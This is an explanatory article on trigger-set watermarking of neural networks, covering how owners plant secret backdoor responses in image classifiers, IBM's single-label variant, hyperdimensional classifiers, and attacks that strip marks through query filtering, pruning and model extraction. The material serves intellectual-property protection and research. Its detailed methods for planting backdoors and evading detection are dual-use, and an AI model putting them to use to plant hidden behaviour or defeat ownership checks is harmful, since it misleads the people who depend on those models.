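# Trigger-set watermarking of image classifiers with shuffled labels: the 2018 method of Adi and colleagues and its extension to sequence models

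## Why a trained model needs a proof of origin, and how it can carry one

Trigger-set watermarking is a technique for showing that one machine-learning model is a copy of another. The model's owner picks a small, secret set of inputs and chooses a label for each, usually a wrong one. These inputs and their labels are called the trigger set. The owner then trains the model to return those labels while answering everything else normally, and the result is called a marked model. If someone else's model later gives the same odd answers, the owner has evidence of copying. The name comes from digital watermarking, the older practice of hiding a signal in a picture, film or recording so that the owner can prove its origin.

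The best-known trigger-set watermark for image classifiers comes from Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. Their trigger set held 100 abstract images with randomly drawn labels. In a later variant, the owner shuffles the labels of ordinary training images. Some papers also attribute that variant to Adi and colleagues, but their 2018 experiments did not include it.

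### A copied classifier

Suppose a company has paid people to label tens of thousands of photographs and has trained a model to sort pictures into ten classes, including automobiles, birds and ships. It licenses the model to a customer for internal use and sends over the file. A year later, a web service opens that does the same job. A visitor uploads a picture, and the page shows only a one-word label, such as "automobile". The company thinks the service is running its model, but the operator says it trained the model itself. The company has to show where this suspect model came from without being able to inspect it.

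The company's model is a classifier, a function that takes an input (here the pixel values of a picture) and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. It usually computes a confidence value for every class and returns the class with the highest value. Its weights, often millions of numbers, determine how it maps inputs to labels. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs agree with the labels in the training set, which pairs example inputs with presumably correct labels. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that the trainer held back. Much of the research on marking models uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing scores 10% on it, and a good network of 2018 scored about 93%.

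A trained model can be copied in seconds. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) lists what making one requires, including large and often proprietary data, heavy computation and the time of specialists who tune the network. This difference in effort and resources is the commercial reason for wanting a proof of origin.

### Why comparing weights fails

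A file hash can identify a copied model only if the customer put the original file online unchanged. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on new data or at a low learning rate (in small steps). It changes the weights slightly, and therefore the hash, but leaves the accuracy the same or improves it. Adi and colleagues rule out hashes of the weights for this reason. They also point out that customers often fine-tune a model they have bought as more data comes in, so the change may not be an attempt to disguise the model.

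Measuring how similar two models' weights are works better than checking for an exact match, because light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. But a copier can change the weights a lot without changing the model's outputs. Suppose one layer computes h = φ(Wx), where W is a table of weights and φ is a fixed function applied to each entry separately, and the next layer computes Vh. The copier can reorder the units of the first layer with a permutation matrix P, so that W becomes PW, and undo the reordering in the next layer, so that V becomes VPᵀ. The result is VPᵀφ(PWx) = VPᵀPφ(Wx) = Vφ(Wx), the same output as before for every input. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this symmetry as a reason why two networks that compute essentially the same function can have very different weights. A layer of 512 units has 512 factorial such orderings, all of which give the same outputs.

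The trick also works on large models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) shuffled hidden units in fine-tuned derivatives of four well-known language models, each with about seven billion weights. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, lost more than 93% of its signal in every case. The paper offers a better score that reordering barely changes, so comparing weights can still work. But this requires access to the weights, and in the company's case only the operator has them.

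Outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but not its weights. White-box access would include the weights. Black-box access is a normal way to sell a model. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues surveyed such services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Amazon and Google offered only black-box access to the models that customers trained on their platforms. A court might order the operator to hand over the model file, but the company would first need grounds for asking.

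Someone can also copy a model without having its file. In model extraction, the copier sends inputs to a model, records its outputs and trains a new model to imitate them. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a simple digit classifier from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree from another provider with 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. These attacks relied on the confidence values that the services returned. With labels alone, the researchers still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Returning only a label therefore slows extraction but does not prevent it. When the copied model is a neural network, the copier trains new weights, possibly in a network of a different shape, so comparing weights may reveal nothing even if both files are available.

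Extraction of language models has since become a dispute between large firms and governments. It is usually called distillation, which is also a routine and legitimate way for a developer to make a smaller version of its own model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude. That September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation that named six Chinese companies.

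### What the answers can reveal

The company therefore has only the answers on the page to examine. Ordinary answers are little use as proof of origin, because independently trained classifiers agree whenever both are correct. If two classifiers each have a test accuracy of 93%, both are right on at least 86% of the test pictures. The company needs inputs on which its own model gives answers that an independently trained model would be unlikely to give. The direct way to get such answers is to train the model to give them.

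Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did the most to settle whether a network can learn arbitrary answers and still do its job, though they were not studying ownership. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they wanted to know why large networks do well on pictures they have never seen. They trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. In the copy, a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog" and the next ship "automobile". Because these labels follow no rule, a network can get them right only by memorising them picture by picture.

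The networks learned nearly all of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, a small version of Inception with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on its 50,000 randomly labelled training pictures. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also reached 100% in training, and 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception returned the assigned random label for 95.20% of the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not retune anything for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true ones.

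Another experiment in the same paper is closer to what a model's owner does. The researchers corrupted only some of the labels. Each picture kept its true label or, with probability p, received a random class. At every level of p, the network fitted the whole training set perfectly, including the random labels, and its test error rose gradually with p. It learned the pattern that remained in the data and memorised the exceptions. A hundred wrong labels among 50,000 correct ones is only 0.2%, at the very bottom of that range, so one would expect the loss of accuracy to be slight.

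Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so 103,272 weights would be enough for 50,000 training pictures and 100 secret ones. That is about a sixteenth of what the small Inception has. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Experiments show that ordinary training usually finds them, but AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit the random labels once the researchers switched on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. An owner who wants to plant a trigger set therefore has some reason to check that the training settings allow it.

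Theorists still disagree about what the result means. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets it as showing that deep networks are not a simple class of models even in practice, but still generalise well on natural data, which classical theory does not explain. An owner can use a network's spare capacity for a watermark without resolving this question. As Li and colleagues describe it from an engineering perspective, a network has so many more weights than its task requires that many different settings perform about equally well, and the owner can choose one that also carries a message.

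### A backdoor used as a mark

A model has a backdoor if it has been trained to give chosen responses to chosen inputs. In computer security the word usually describes an attack, in which someone plants a hidden response in a model that other people will rely on. Here the term is neutral, and the model's owner plants the backdoor. Adi and colleagues define a backdoor as a set T of inputs together with a rule that gives each input in T a label different from the true one. A model M carries the backdoor if it meets two conditions for some small error rate ε. On inputs outside T, M returns a label other than the true one with probability at most ε, which keeps the model accurate enough to sell. On inputs in T, M returns a label other than the planted one with probability at most ε, which lets the owner read the mark from the model's responses.

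In the running case, the company would have trained the trigger set into its classifier before the customer received the file. Once the web service appears, the company uploads the secret pictures like any other visitor and measures the recovery rate, which is the share of them that get the planted label. The operator does not have to cooperate or even know about the test. *DeepTracer* (2025) also relies on predicted labels alone, and a suspect model counts as stolen when the share of matches passes a preset threshold. A high recovery rate does not prove ownership by itself, since anyone can query a model first and write down a "secret" list afterwards. The owner therefore also needs a commitment, a cryptographic record made beforehand that fixes the list without revealing it.

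### Marks in weights and marks in behaviour

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, put a mark in the network's weights. They chose one layer of an image classifier, averaged its filters (small grids of weights) into a single list w of 576 numbers, and drew a secret random matrix X with one row for each bit of the message. Bit j is 1 if the sum of Xⱼᵢwᵢ over all i is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. During training they added a penalty that pushed every bit towards its intended value, so the network learned weights that both classified images and encoded the message. A 256-bit mark left the test error on CIFAR-10 at 7.97%, against 8.04% without it. Every bit survived fine-tuning, as well as the removal of 65% of the layer's weights. The mark can therefore hold a long message and withstand these changes. But the verifier, the third party such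 as a court's expert who tests the owner's claim, needs w to compute the sums, and the web page shows only a label, so nobody outside could read the mark even if it were intact on the operator's server.

Li and colleagues call a mark in the weights static and a mark in the behaviour dynamic, and note that only dynamic marks allow black-box checking. A static mark can encode a serial number, which would let the owner identify the customer who leaked the file, whereas checking a black-box mark more often gives only a yes-or-no result. An owner with many customers could plant a different trigger set in each copy, but this would require more training and more secrets to keep. Being able to check from outside still seems to have mattered more, since *ComMark* (2025) describes black-box schemes as more practical and more widely adopted.

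Both kinds differ from the watermarks that developers put into the text and images their systems generate. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, makes imperceptible changes to the pixels of a generated picture, and a detector can later find the signal in the picture alone. This mark helps to establish that a machine made the picture, but it is not designed to establish who trained the machine or whether somebody copied it. Adi and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and an earlier scheme for machine translation, which marked the translations but not the model that produced them. The company's classifier could hardly hide a signal within a single answer, which is just one of ten possible words, so the mark has to lie in which word it returns for which picture.

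Work since 2018 has introduced other names for trigger-set watermarking. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) treats model watermarking as "invasive fingerprinting", and calls it "pair-based" when the owner trains a language model to memorise particular queries and their responses. These pairs are a trigger set made of text instead of images. "Intrinsic fingerprinting" looks for traits that a trained model already has, without planting any.

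## The 2018 method: abstract images with random labels

Watermarking a classifier with the 2018 method takes little more than ordinary training. Adi and colleagues fed the network their 100 abstract images a few at a time, along with its normal training data. The example image in their paper was randomly assigned the label "automobile".

### The construction

Suppose the model has C classes. Training works through the owner's pictures in batches, small groups of B pictures, and adjusts the weights once after each batch. One pass through the whole set is an epoch. To plant the trigger set, the owner takes these steps:

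1. Collect n abstract pictures t₁, …, tₙ that have nothing to do with the model's task. In the 2018 experiments, n was 100.
2. For each picture tᵢ, draw a class ℓᵢ at random from the C classes. Keep the pairs (tᵢ, ℓᵢ) secret.
3. Start from random weights, or from the weights of a finished model.
4. Take the next batch of B training pictures and append k pictures sampled from the trigger set, each with its drawn label.
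5. Compute the loss over all B + k pictures and adjust the weights to lower it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the planned number of epochs.
7. Measure the model's test accuracy, and its recovery rate on the n triggers.

The loss in step 5 is the negative log-likelihood, a standard measure of error for classifiers. If the network gives label y a probability of p(y | x) for picture x, the average loss on the enlarged batch is

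L = −(1/(B + k)) Σ log p(y | x),

where y is the true label for an ordinary picture and the drawn label for a trigger. A ten-class network that has not yet learned a trigger might give its label a probability of 0.1, which adds 2.3 to the sum. Once the probability has risen to 0.99, the trigger adds only 0.01. Training therefore pushes hardest on the triggers that the network still gets wrong. Unlike the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, this one adds no special penalty to the loss. The owner controls the strength of the mark through the data, chiefly through k.

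Adi and colleagues tried k = 2, 4 and 8 triggers per batch and got the best results with 2, though they give no figures for 4 or 8. They suspect the reason is batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the values inside a network, using the mean and variance of the current batch during training and running averages of both once the model is in use. They conjecture that more triggers per batch make training focus more on the trigger set, so that it takes longer to converge on good weights. They did not test this separately, for instance by training a network without batch normalisation.

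All the experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the researchers trained it for 60 epochs in batches of 100. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they cut it tenfold every 20 epochs. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures make 500 batches, so adding two triggers to each batch gives 1,000 per epoch. The network therefore trains on each of the 100 triggers ten times per epoch on average, or 600 times in total, and on each ordinary picture once per epoch, or 60 times in total. Counting repeats, triggers make up almost 2% of the pictures it trains on. With k = 8, each trigger would have come up 40 times per epoch, and triggers would have made up 7.4% of every batch.

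The training script that Adi and colleagues published watermarks a CIFAR-10 model with a single command, which sets the same batch size, number of epochs and k. The download includes their trigger pictures. An owner protecting a real model should supply different pictures, which the script allows, because the published ones are not secret.

### Marking during training or afterwards

In step 3, the owner can either train a marked classifier from scratch or mark one that is already trained. Training from scratch means including the triggers from the first batch onwards. This takes about 2% more computation than training the same model unmarked, since each batch holds 102 pictures instead of 100. To mark a finished classifier, the owner continues its training with triggers in every batch.

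In the 2018 experiments, models marked from scratch and models marked after training both learned the whole trigger set. However, later fine-tuning removes the mark much more easily from a model marked after training, so Adi and colleagues used only models marked from scratch in the rest of their tests. In the running case, the company would do best to plan for the mark before it trains the classifier.

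### Accuracy with and without the mark

The watermark had almost no effect on the models' test accuracy. The table shows the test accuracy and the recovery rate on the 100 triggers that Adi and colleagues reported. They did not report results for an ImageNet model watermarked after training.

| Data set | Model | Test accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
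| | Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| | Marked afterwards | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| | Marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| | Marked afterwards | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| | Marked from scratch | 66.51% | 100% |

The differences in accuracy are small and go in both directions. On CIFAR-10, the model marked from scratch got 39 more of the 10,000 test pictures right than the unmarked one. On CIFAR-100, it got 34 fewer. At an accuracy of about 93%, the random choice of 10,000 test pictures gives a standard error of roughly 0.25 percentage points, and accuracy also varies a little between training runs with different random starting weights. Adi and colleagues give one figure per model, without the spread over repeated runs, so their results cannot rule out a loss of a few tenths of a point, though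 a loss of several points would have been hard to miss.

For ImageNet, Adi and colleagues trained in batches of 256 for only 30 epochs to save computing, which left both models slightly below the published accuracies for ResNet-18. The correct label was among the five most confident guesses on 87.11% of test images for the unmarked model and 87.21% for the marked one. On the triggers, the unmarked model never had the owner's label among its top five guesses, while the marked model always ranked it first.

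The unmarked models recover about as many trigger labels as expected by chance. With ten classes, a model not trained on the trigger set should match about 10 of 100 labels, and 7 is well within normal variation. The expected number is 1 with 100 classes and 0.1 with 1,000.

### Why the pictures and the labels are random

Adi and colleagues chose the set at random mainly to stop a false claimant from preparing a list that would work on models the claimant has never seen. If the owner instead gave each abstract image the class it most resembles, an independently trained model might well return many of the same labels, and anyone who knew the rule could use it to claim other people's models.

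Because the trigger labels are random, an unrelated model matches them only by chance, even if it strongly favors some classes. For example, a model that labels every abstract image "frog" would match about ten of the 100 triggers, because the owner drew the labels uniformly from ten classes and about ten of them are "frog". More generally, if a model returns class c for a given trigger with probability q(c), and there are C classes, the chance of a match is the sum of q(c) × 1/C over all classes. This is always 1/C because the q(c) add up to 1.

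In their formal analysis, Adi and colleagues assumed that an unmarked model returns every class equally often on inputs that have no true label. Real networks may not do this. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, point out that the owner does not need the assumption. If the labels are drawn uniformly at random from C classes, an unmarked model matches each label with probability 1/C, whatever its bias.

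Randomness also lets the owner reveal some pairs without giving away the rest, which matters for proving ownership in public. The pictures are unrelated and each label is drawn independently, so someone who has seen 50 pairs learns nothing about the other 50. With ten classes, all 10⁵⁰ labellings of the remaining pictures are still equally likely, and the observer does not have those pictures either.

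Adi and colleagues also argue that random pictures with random labels make attacks based on backpropagation "extremely hard", but they did not run such an attack to test this. Backpropagation is the calculation that training uses to work out how each weight affects the loss. A copier who has the model file can hold the weights fixed and use the same calculation to change the pixels of an input until the network gives some class a high probability. If all the triggers shared a pattern, such a search might find it.

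Random labels would achieve much of this with any pictures. The main reason to use abstract ones is to keep customers from noticing the watermark. Baum (2018), one of the method's inventors, explains in *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property* that the group planted the errors outside the range of inputs that the model would normally receive. He compares this to altering a mathematical function only far from where anybody will evaluate it. Customers who send in photographs of cars and birds notice nothing, and would have to try a very large number of inputs to find the watermark by chance. An abstract picture also has no true label, so every class counts as wrong for it and the owner does not have to check whether a randomly drawn label happens to be correct.

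In the conclusion of the 2018 paper, Adi and colleagues describe the method as using "random training instances", which could mean pictures from the training set. Baum is clearer in his post, where he describes the triggers as random images unrelated to the data set.

### IBM's version: one label for every trigger

A group at IBM published a close relative of the method in the same year. Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) called their paper *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, and later work usually cites it under the name of Jialong Zhang, who is not the Zhang of the random-label experiments. In their conference slides, Adi and colleagues describe it as "Same technique, different choice of trigger set". Four of the IBM researchers also patented the method, and the patent, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*,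 sets out three ways of making triggers:

- **Added content.** The owner takes photographs of automobiles from the training set, stamps the word "TEST" on each, and relabels them "airplane".
- **Unrelated pictures.** The owner adds pictures from outside the task, such as a handwritten "1", and labels them "airplane".
- **Noise.** The owner adds Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) to training photographs and labels the results "airplane".

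Training then uses the normal data and the triggers together, as in the method of Adi and colleagues. The patent also allows different triggers to have different labels, but each model typically has one trigger pattern and one label.

With a single label, the network can learn a rule instead of memorising each trigger. A model that has learned to classify any automobile with "TEST" on it as an airplane will do so for photographs it has never seen, so the owner can keep making new triggers. The labels of the 100 abstract pictures follow no rule, so the owner has only those 100 triggers. A rule is also easier to expose, since one stamped photograph and its label are enough to reveal it. For noise, Gu and colleagues expect that the network might either memorise the particular noise it was shown or respond to any noise of the same kind.

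Gu and colleagues write that one query is enough to detect a copy, which seems too optimistic for the unrelated pictures. A ten-class model has to return some class for a handwritten "1", and a model that was not copied could easily classify such shapes as "airplane". It would then match on every trigger of this type, but on only about a tenth of them if the labels were random. The stamped photographs are better evidence because an accurate model should classify a car with a small logo on it as an automobile, so a consistent answer of "airplane" needs some explanation.

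The single-label approach has been influential. According to *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN)*, most black-box watermarks build on the IBM group's work. The chip maker NXP offers a tool of this type. The owner uploads a secret drawing, and the software overlays it on pictures tied to one target class. The owner also uploads at least one similar drawing that is not the trigger, because otherwise the model might learn to assign any picture with an overlay to the target class.

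### The recipe in 2026: hyperdimensional classifiers

In October 2026, Poursiami and colleagues applied the method of Adi and colleagues to a quite different type of classifier, based on hyperdimensional computing, which turns each input into a very long list of numbers (10,000 in this study). The model keeps one such list for each class, called the class's prototype, and assigns an input to the class whose prototype points in the most similar direction. These models train quickly and need little energy, so they suit small devices. These devices often leave the developer's control, and whoever holds one may be able to read out the model.

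The researchers generated all 50 triggers from a secret key rather than collecting pictures. The triggers were simple geometric patterns for the two image data sets, and random numbers for spoken letters and for readings from a smartphone's motion sensors. The key also determined the random labels, with each class equally likely. With this method, an owner can store a short key instead of a folder of pictures, and can commit to the key before releasing the model.

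How often the model meets the triggers depends on what they call the exposure ratio, ρ, the number of trigger instances divided by the number N of ordinary training examples. With K different triggers, each one appears

R = max(1, ⌈ρN/K⌉)

times in the training data, where the brackets mean rounding up. The main experiments set ρ to 1%. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the owner's share of the training data is 43,200 pictures. The formula gives 432/50 = 8.64, so each trigger appears nine times. By the same measure, the exposure ratio in the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10 was 2%.

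Two of the three classifiers, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, learned the triggers almost perfectly, returning the owner's label on 47.7 to 50 of the 50 triggers, averaged over three runs on each data set. Conventional neural networks trained for comparison did about the same. AdaptHD lost at most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy and OnlineHD at most 0.58. To accept a claim at a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand, Poursiami and colleagues require 14 matches out of 50 with ten classes, 8 with 26 classes and 18 with six. They checked these thresholds in 36,000 trials per data set on models unconnected with the key. False alarms occurred in 0.014% to 0.067% of trials, about as often as the theory predicts.

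The third classifier, Vanilla HDC, failed on all four data sets, with 3 to 7.7 matches. It builds each prototype in a single pass by adding up the lists of all the examples in the class. On MNIST, this combines nine copies of a trigger with more than 4,000 ordinary pictures, and nine are usually too few for the classifier to learn the trigger's label. AdaptHD and OnlineHD go through the data repeatedly and change the prototypes only when they misclassify an example, so they keep making corrections until they classify the trigger correctly. The loss in the 2018 method has a similar effect on a neural network.

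Repeating the triggers more often helped Vanilla HDC only in some cases. An exposure ratio of 15% was enough on MNIST and 7.5% on the spoken letters, with little loss of accuracy. The motion data needed 25%, and accuracy fell a lot. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the mark failed the stricter test even at 50%. The watermarking method therefore seems to depend on training that revisits misclassified examples.

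Poursiami and colleagues also tried to damage the marks. After continued training on fresh data, AdaptHD and OnlineHD still had at least 42 matches on average. They then ran AdaptHD on a chip with the voltage set too low and the clock speed too high, and could still read the mark after accuracy had fallen by as much as 22 points.

Planting a rival trigger set did more harm. The neural networks kept at least 49 of the owner's 50 labels, but AdaptHD and OnlineHD kept only 14 to 38 while learning nearly all of the rival's. The researchers conclude that a rival cannot erase the owner's mark without ruining the model. Their results mostly support this, but on the motion data, where accuracy fell by an average of only 1.19 points, one of three AdaptHD runs fell below the stricter threshold. That run still passed the looser test, which allows one false alarm in a hundred.

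Model extraction removed the mark every time, including from the neural networks. The new models agreed with the originals on 85% to 99% of predictions, but their matches on the triggers fell to about chance level. The copier had sent in only ordinary inputs, so the recorded answers carried no information about the triggers. Because the errors are planted where customers won't come across them, a copier who queries the model like a customer won't pick them up either.

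## Building the trigger set from training images with shuffled labels

An owner can also build the trigger set from ordinary training images by changing only their labels. For example, the model learns to classify one particular photograph of a ship as "frog" while still classifying other ships as "ship". The owner embeds and tests this trigger set in much the same way as one made of abstract images.

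### Where the variant comes from

Some papers credit Adi and colleagues with the idea of using training images with shuffled labels. Tan, Wong and Chan (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, embedded trigger sets in recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time. For a model that reads handwritten digits pixel by pixel, they say they follow Adi and colleagues and describe picking random training images and shuffling their labels.

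In the implementation section of their 2018 paper, Adi and colleagues write that, for simplicity, they take triggers from inputs that have no true label, which rules out labelled training images. The ambiguous wording of the paper's conclusion may have suggested otherwise. Their theory is broader and allows any set of inputs with wrong labels, including relabelled photographs. Their proof that nobody can prepare a false claim in advance covers both kinds of input.

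*ChainMarks* (2025) correctly describes the 2018 method as pairing abstract images with labels drawn from all the classes. *DeepTracer* also lists it as a method that uses abstract images, and separately lists a 2023 method that gives random labels to original training samples.

Namba and Sakuma (2019) proposed using unaltered training images as a method of its own in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*. Kallas and Furon (2022) use such images in *ROSE* and credit them as the source. It helps to treat the images and the labels as separate choices, as *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) does. That study builds sets of 200 triggers from training images or from photographs of house numbers, and tests each kind with one fixed label and with various labels.

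### Three ways to change the labels

Suppose the owner picks s training images for a model with C classes, and nᵢ of them belong to class i. There are three common ways to relabel them:

- **Permute.** The owner collects the s true labels, shuffles them and deals them out again.
- **Draw independently.** The owner ignores the true labels and draws each new one at random from all C classes.
- **Draw only wrong labels.** The owner draws each new label at random from the C − 1 classes that are wrong for that picture.

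A permutation leaves some labels unchanged. A picture of class i is equally likely to receive any of the s labels, and nᵢ of those are its own class, so it keeps its true label with probability nᵢ/s. Class i has nᵢ such pictures. Adding up over all classes gives the expected number of unchanged labels:

Σ nᵢ × (nᵢ/s) = (Σ nᵢ²)/s.

With 100 images in ten equal classes, a shuffle leaves an average of 10 × 10²/100 = 10 labels unchanged. The standard deviation is about 3, so a single shuffle will usually leave between 4 and 16 true labels in place. These triggers don't help prove ownership, because any accurate model returns the true label. Uneven classes increase the number of unchanged labels. If 55 of the 100 images show ships and the other nine classes have five images each, the average rises to 32.5.

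Drawing labels independently leaves s/C of them unchanged on average, regardless of how the images are spread over the classes. For 100 images and ten classes, that is again 10. The two procedures can differ when there are more classes. If the owner takes 100 ImageNet images from 100 different classes, permuting their labels leaves one unchanged on average, while drawing labels independently from all 1,000 classes leaves 0.1 unchanged.

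Unchanged labels also conflict with Adi and colleagues' verification procedure, which first rejects the whole claim if even one trigger carries its true label. If an owner draws 100 labels independently from ten classes, the chance that all are wrong is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The owner therefore has to discard the correctly labeled triggers, which leaves about 90, or draw only wrong labels from the start, as Namba and Sakuma do.

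Another drawback of a permutation is that the labels are no longer independent. Anyone who knows the 100 pictures also knows that each label occurs ten times. This reduces the number of possible labellings from 10¹⁰⁰ to about 2 × 10⁹², which is still far too many to guess. But an owner who discloses the pairs a few at a time also reveals a little about the remaining labels each time, and after 99 pairs the last label is certain.

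Drawing each label independently is the easiest method to audit. In Kallas and Furon's scheme, the owner generates the labels from a secret key, so the verifier can run the same generator and confirm that the owner did not pick them by hand. Some images draw their original label by chance, and Kallas and Furon keep these in the set and account for them in the statistics.

Whichever procedure the owner uses, the picture should not also stay in the training data under its true label. If it appears a times with the planted label and b times with the true one, the loss is lowest when the model gives the planted label a probability of a/(a + b), which is one half when each label appears once. Repeating the triggers more often would raise this probability, but removing the originals is simpler. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024) remove them in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (this Li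 is not the author of the 2021 survey).

### Queries that give themselves away

The web service in the running case sorts photographs, so a series of abstract images may look odd to its operator. The operator could return random labels for those images without changing other customers' results. Namba and Sakuma developed an automatic attack of this kind, which they call query modification.

The attack uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. If the operator trains it on ordinary pictures, it rebuilds ordinary pictures well, but stamped words and added noise tend to fade or disappear. Running every query through it would cost the service too much accuracy, so the operator first looks for suspicious queries, using two tests:

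- **Reconstruction test.** The operator measures the squared difference ‖x − A(x)‖² between the picture x and its rebuilt version A(x). A large difference suggests that x is not an ordinary picture.
- **Answer test.** The operator classifies both x and A(x) and compares the two lists of class probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical lists and grows as they differ. A large change suggests that the model's answer depended on something the autoencoder removed.

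The threshold for each test is the value that 95% of the operator's own samples stay below. If a query exceeds either threshold, the service classifies the rebuilt picture instead of the original.

Namba and Sakuma tried this on nine kinds of trigger from earlier work, planted in ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the two tests together detected at least 98% of the triggers with a stamped word or symbol, all of those with added noise, and all the pictures of pure random noise, which another group had proposed as triggers with random labels. But they detected only 27% of the handwritten "1"s that the IBM group had used as unrelated pictures, and only about 4% of them on CIFAR-100.

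When the researchers passed every CIFAR-10 trigger through the autoencoder to rebuild it, the recovery rate stayed at 100% for the handwritten digits but fell to between 2% and 39% for stamped pictures and to 1.4% for noisy ones. But after the researchers pruned the model (set its smallest weights to zero) and briefly retrained it, the recovery rate for the digits was 1%.

It is hard to tell from these results how well the abstract images used as triggers in 2018 would have done. They are less regular than handwritten digits but more regular than pure noise, and those two gave opposite results. Namba and Sakuma left the method of Adi and colleagues out of the comparison because it assumes a trusted third party. That is a weak reason, since the third party is needed only to verify the claim, and they could have planted and attacked abstract images like any other triggers.

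### Relabelled images and exponential weighting

Their own triggers are 30 randomly chosen training images, each with a random wrong label. The operator sees the images without the owner's labels, and the images come from the same source as the training data, so the reconstruction test should flag them about as often as any other ordinary image.

Namba and Sakuma call these triggers perfectly indistinguishable from training samples, which seems a little too strong because the answer test also uses the model's output. If the model has memorised one exact picture of a dog as "cat", it may classify the slightly different rebuilt picture as "dog", and this change could reveal the trigger. Their published detection rates cover only the nine older kinds of trigger, so the evidence that relabelled images escape detection comes from the overall results.

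The remaining problem was pruning and retraining. In preliminary experiments, these quickly removed the planted labels, which Namba and Sakuma blame on overfitting. The network had memorised each exception through many small adjustments, and small weights are the first that pruning deletes. Their remedy, exponential weighting, makes the network rely on its large weights. They first train the model normally. They then replace every weight θᵢ in a layer by

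θᵢ × exp(T|θᵢ|) / maxⱼ exp(T|θⱼ|),

and train again with the triggers included. The largest weight in the layer keeps its value and all others shrink, the smallest ones the most. With T = 2, the value used in all the experiments, and a largest weight of 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.18 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.017. The ratio between the largest weight and the last of these grows from 10 to about 60, so deleting the small weights changes little. The effect depends on the scale of the layer. If its largest weight is only 0.2, the same formula shrinks the others by at most a third.

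The researchers tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The operator had a small sample of separate data, from 600 pictures for MNIST to 5,000 for CIFAR. For pruning, the researchers tried rates from 0% to 90%, retrained for ten epochs, and kept the rate that damaged the mark most without lowering accuracy by more than about ten points. The table gives the test accuracy of the models with relabelled triggers.

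| Data set | Unmarked | Marked | Marked, after pruning | Marked, with query modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| GTSRB | 97.3% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 92.0% | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 67.4% | 56.5% | 62.8% |

The watermark lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Attacks on the watermark could lower it more, by almost ten points when the operator pruned the model on CIFAR-10 and by more than seven when the operator filtered queries on MNIST.

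Namba and Sakuma measured how well the mark survived using the AUC, the probability that a marked model scores higher on the trigger queries than an unmarked one. A value of 1 means the scores never overlap, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 20 queries, their method reached 1 on all four data sets under both attacks, which none of the older methods did. With 10 queries, it reached 1 in almost every case. With 5, its worst result was about 0.85, for traffic signs after pruning.

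These are good results, but an AUC of 1 does not mean that the model still returned every planted label. A model that returned half of them would also be easy to tell from one that returned none. The researchers repeated each measurement 30 times by redrawing queries from the same 30 triggers, not by training new models, so the figures do not show how much the outcome varies between training runs. They also do not fully compare results with and without exponential weighting. The weighting may not always be necessary, since Kallas and Furon trained on relabelled images without it and lost few of the planted labels to gentle fine-tuning.

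### What the contradictions cost

An abstract image has few neighbours in the training data, so the model can learn any label for it without conflict with its other training examples. A ship relabelled "frog" is surrounded by thousands of pictures labelled "ship". To return "frog" for it, the model has to learn an exception in the region where customers' pictures also fall.

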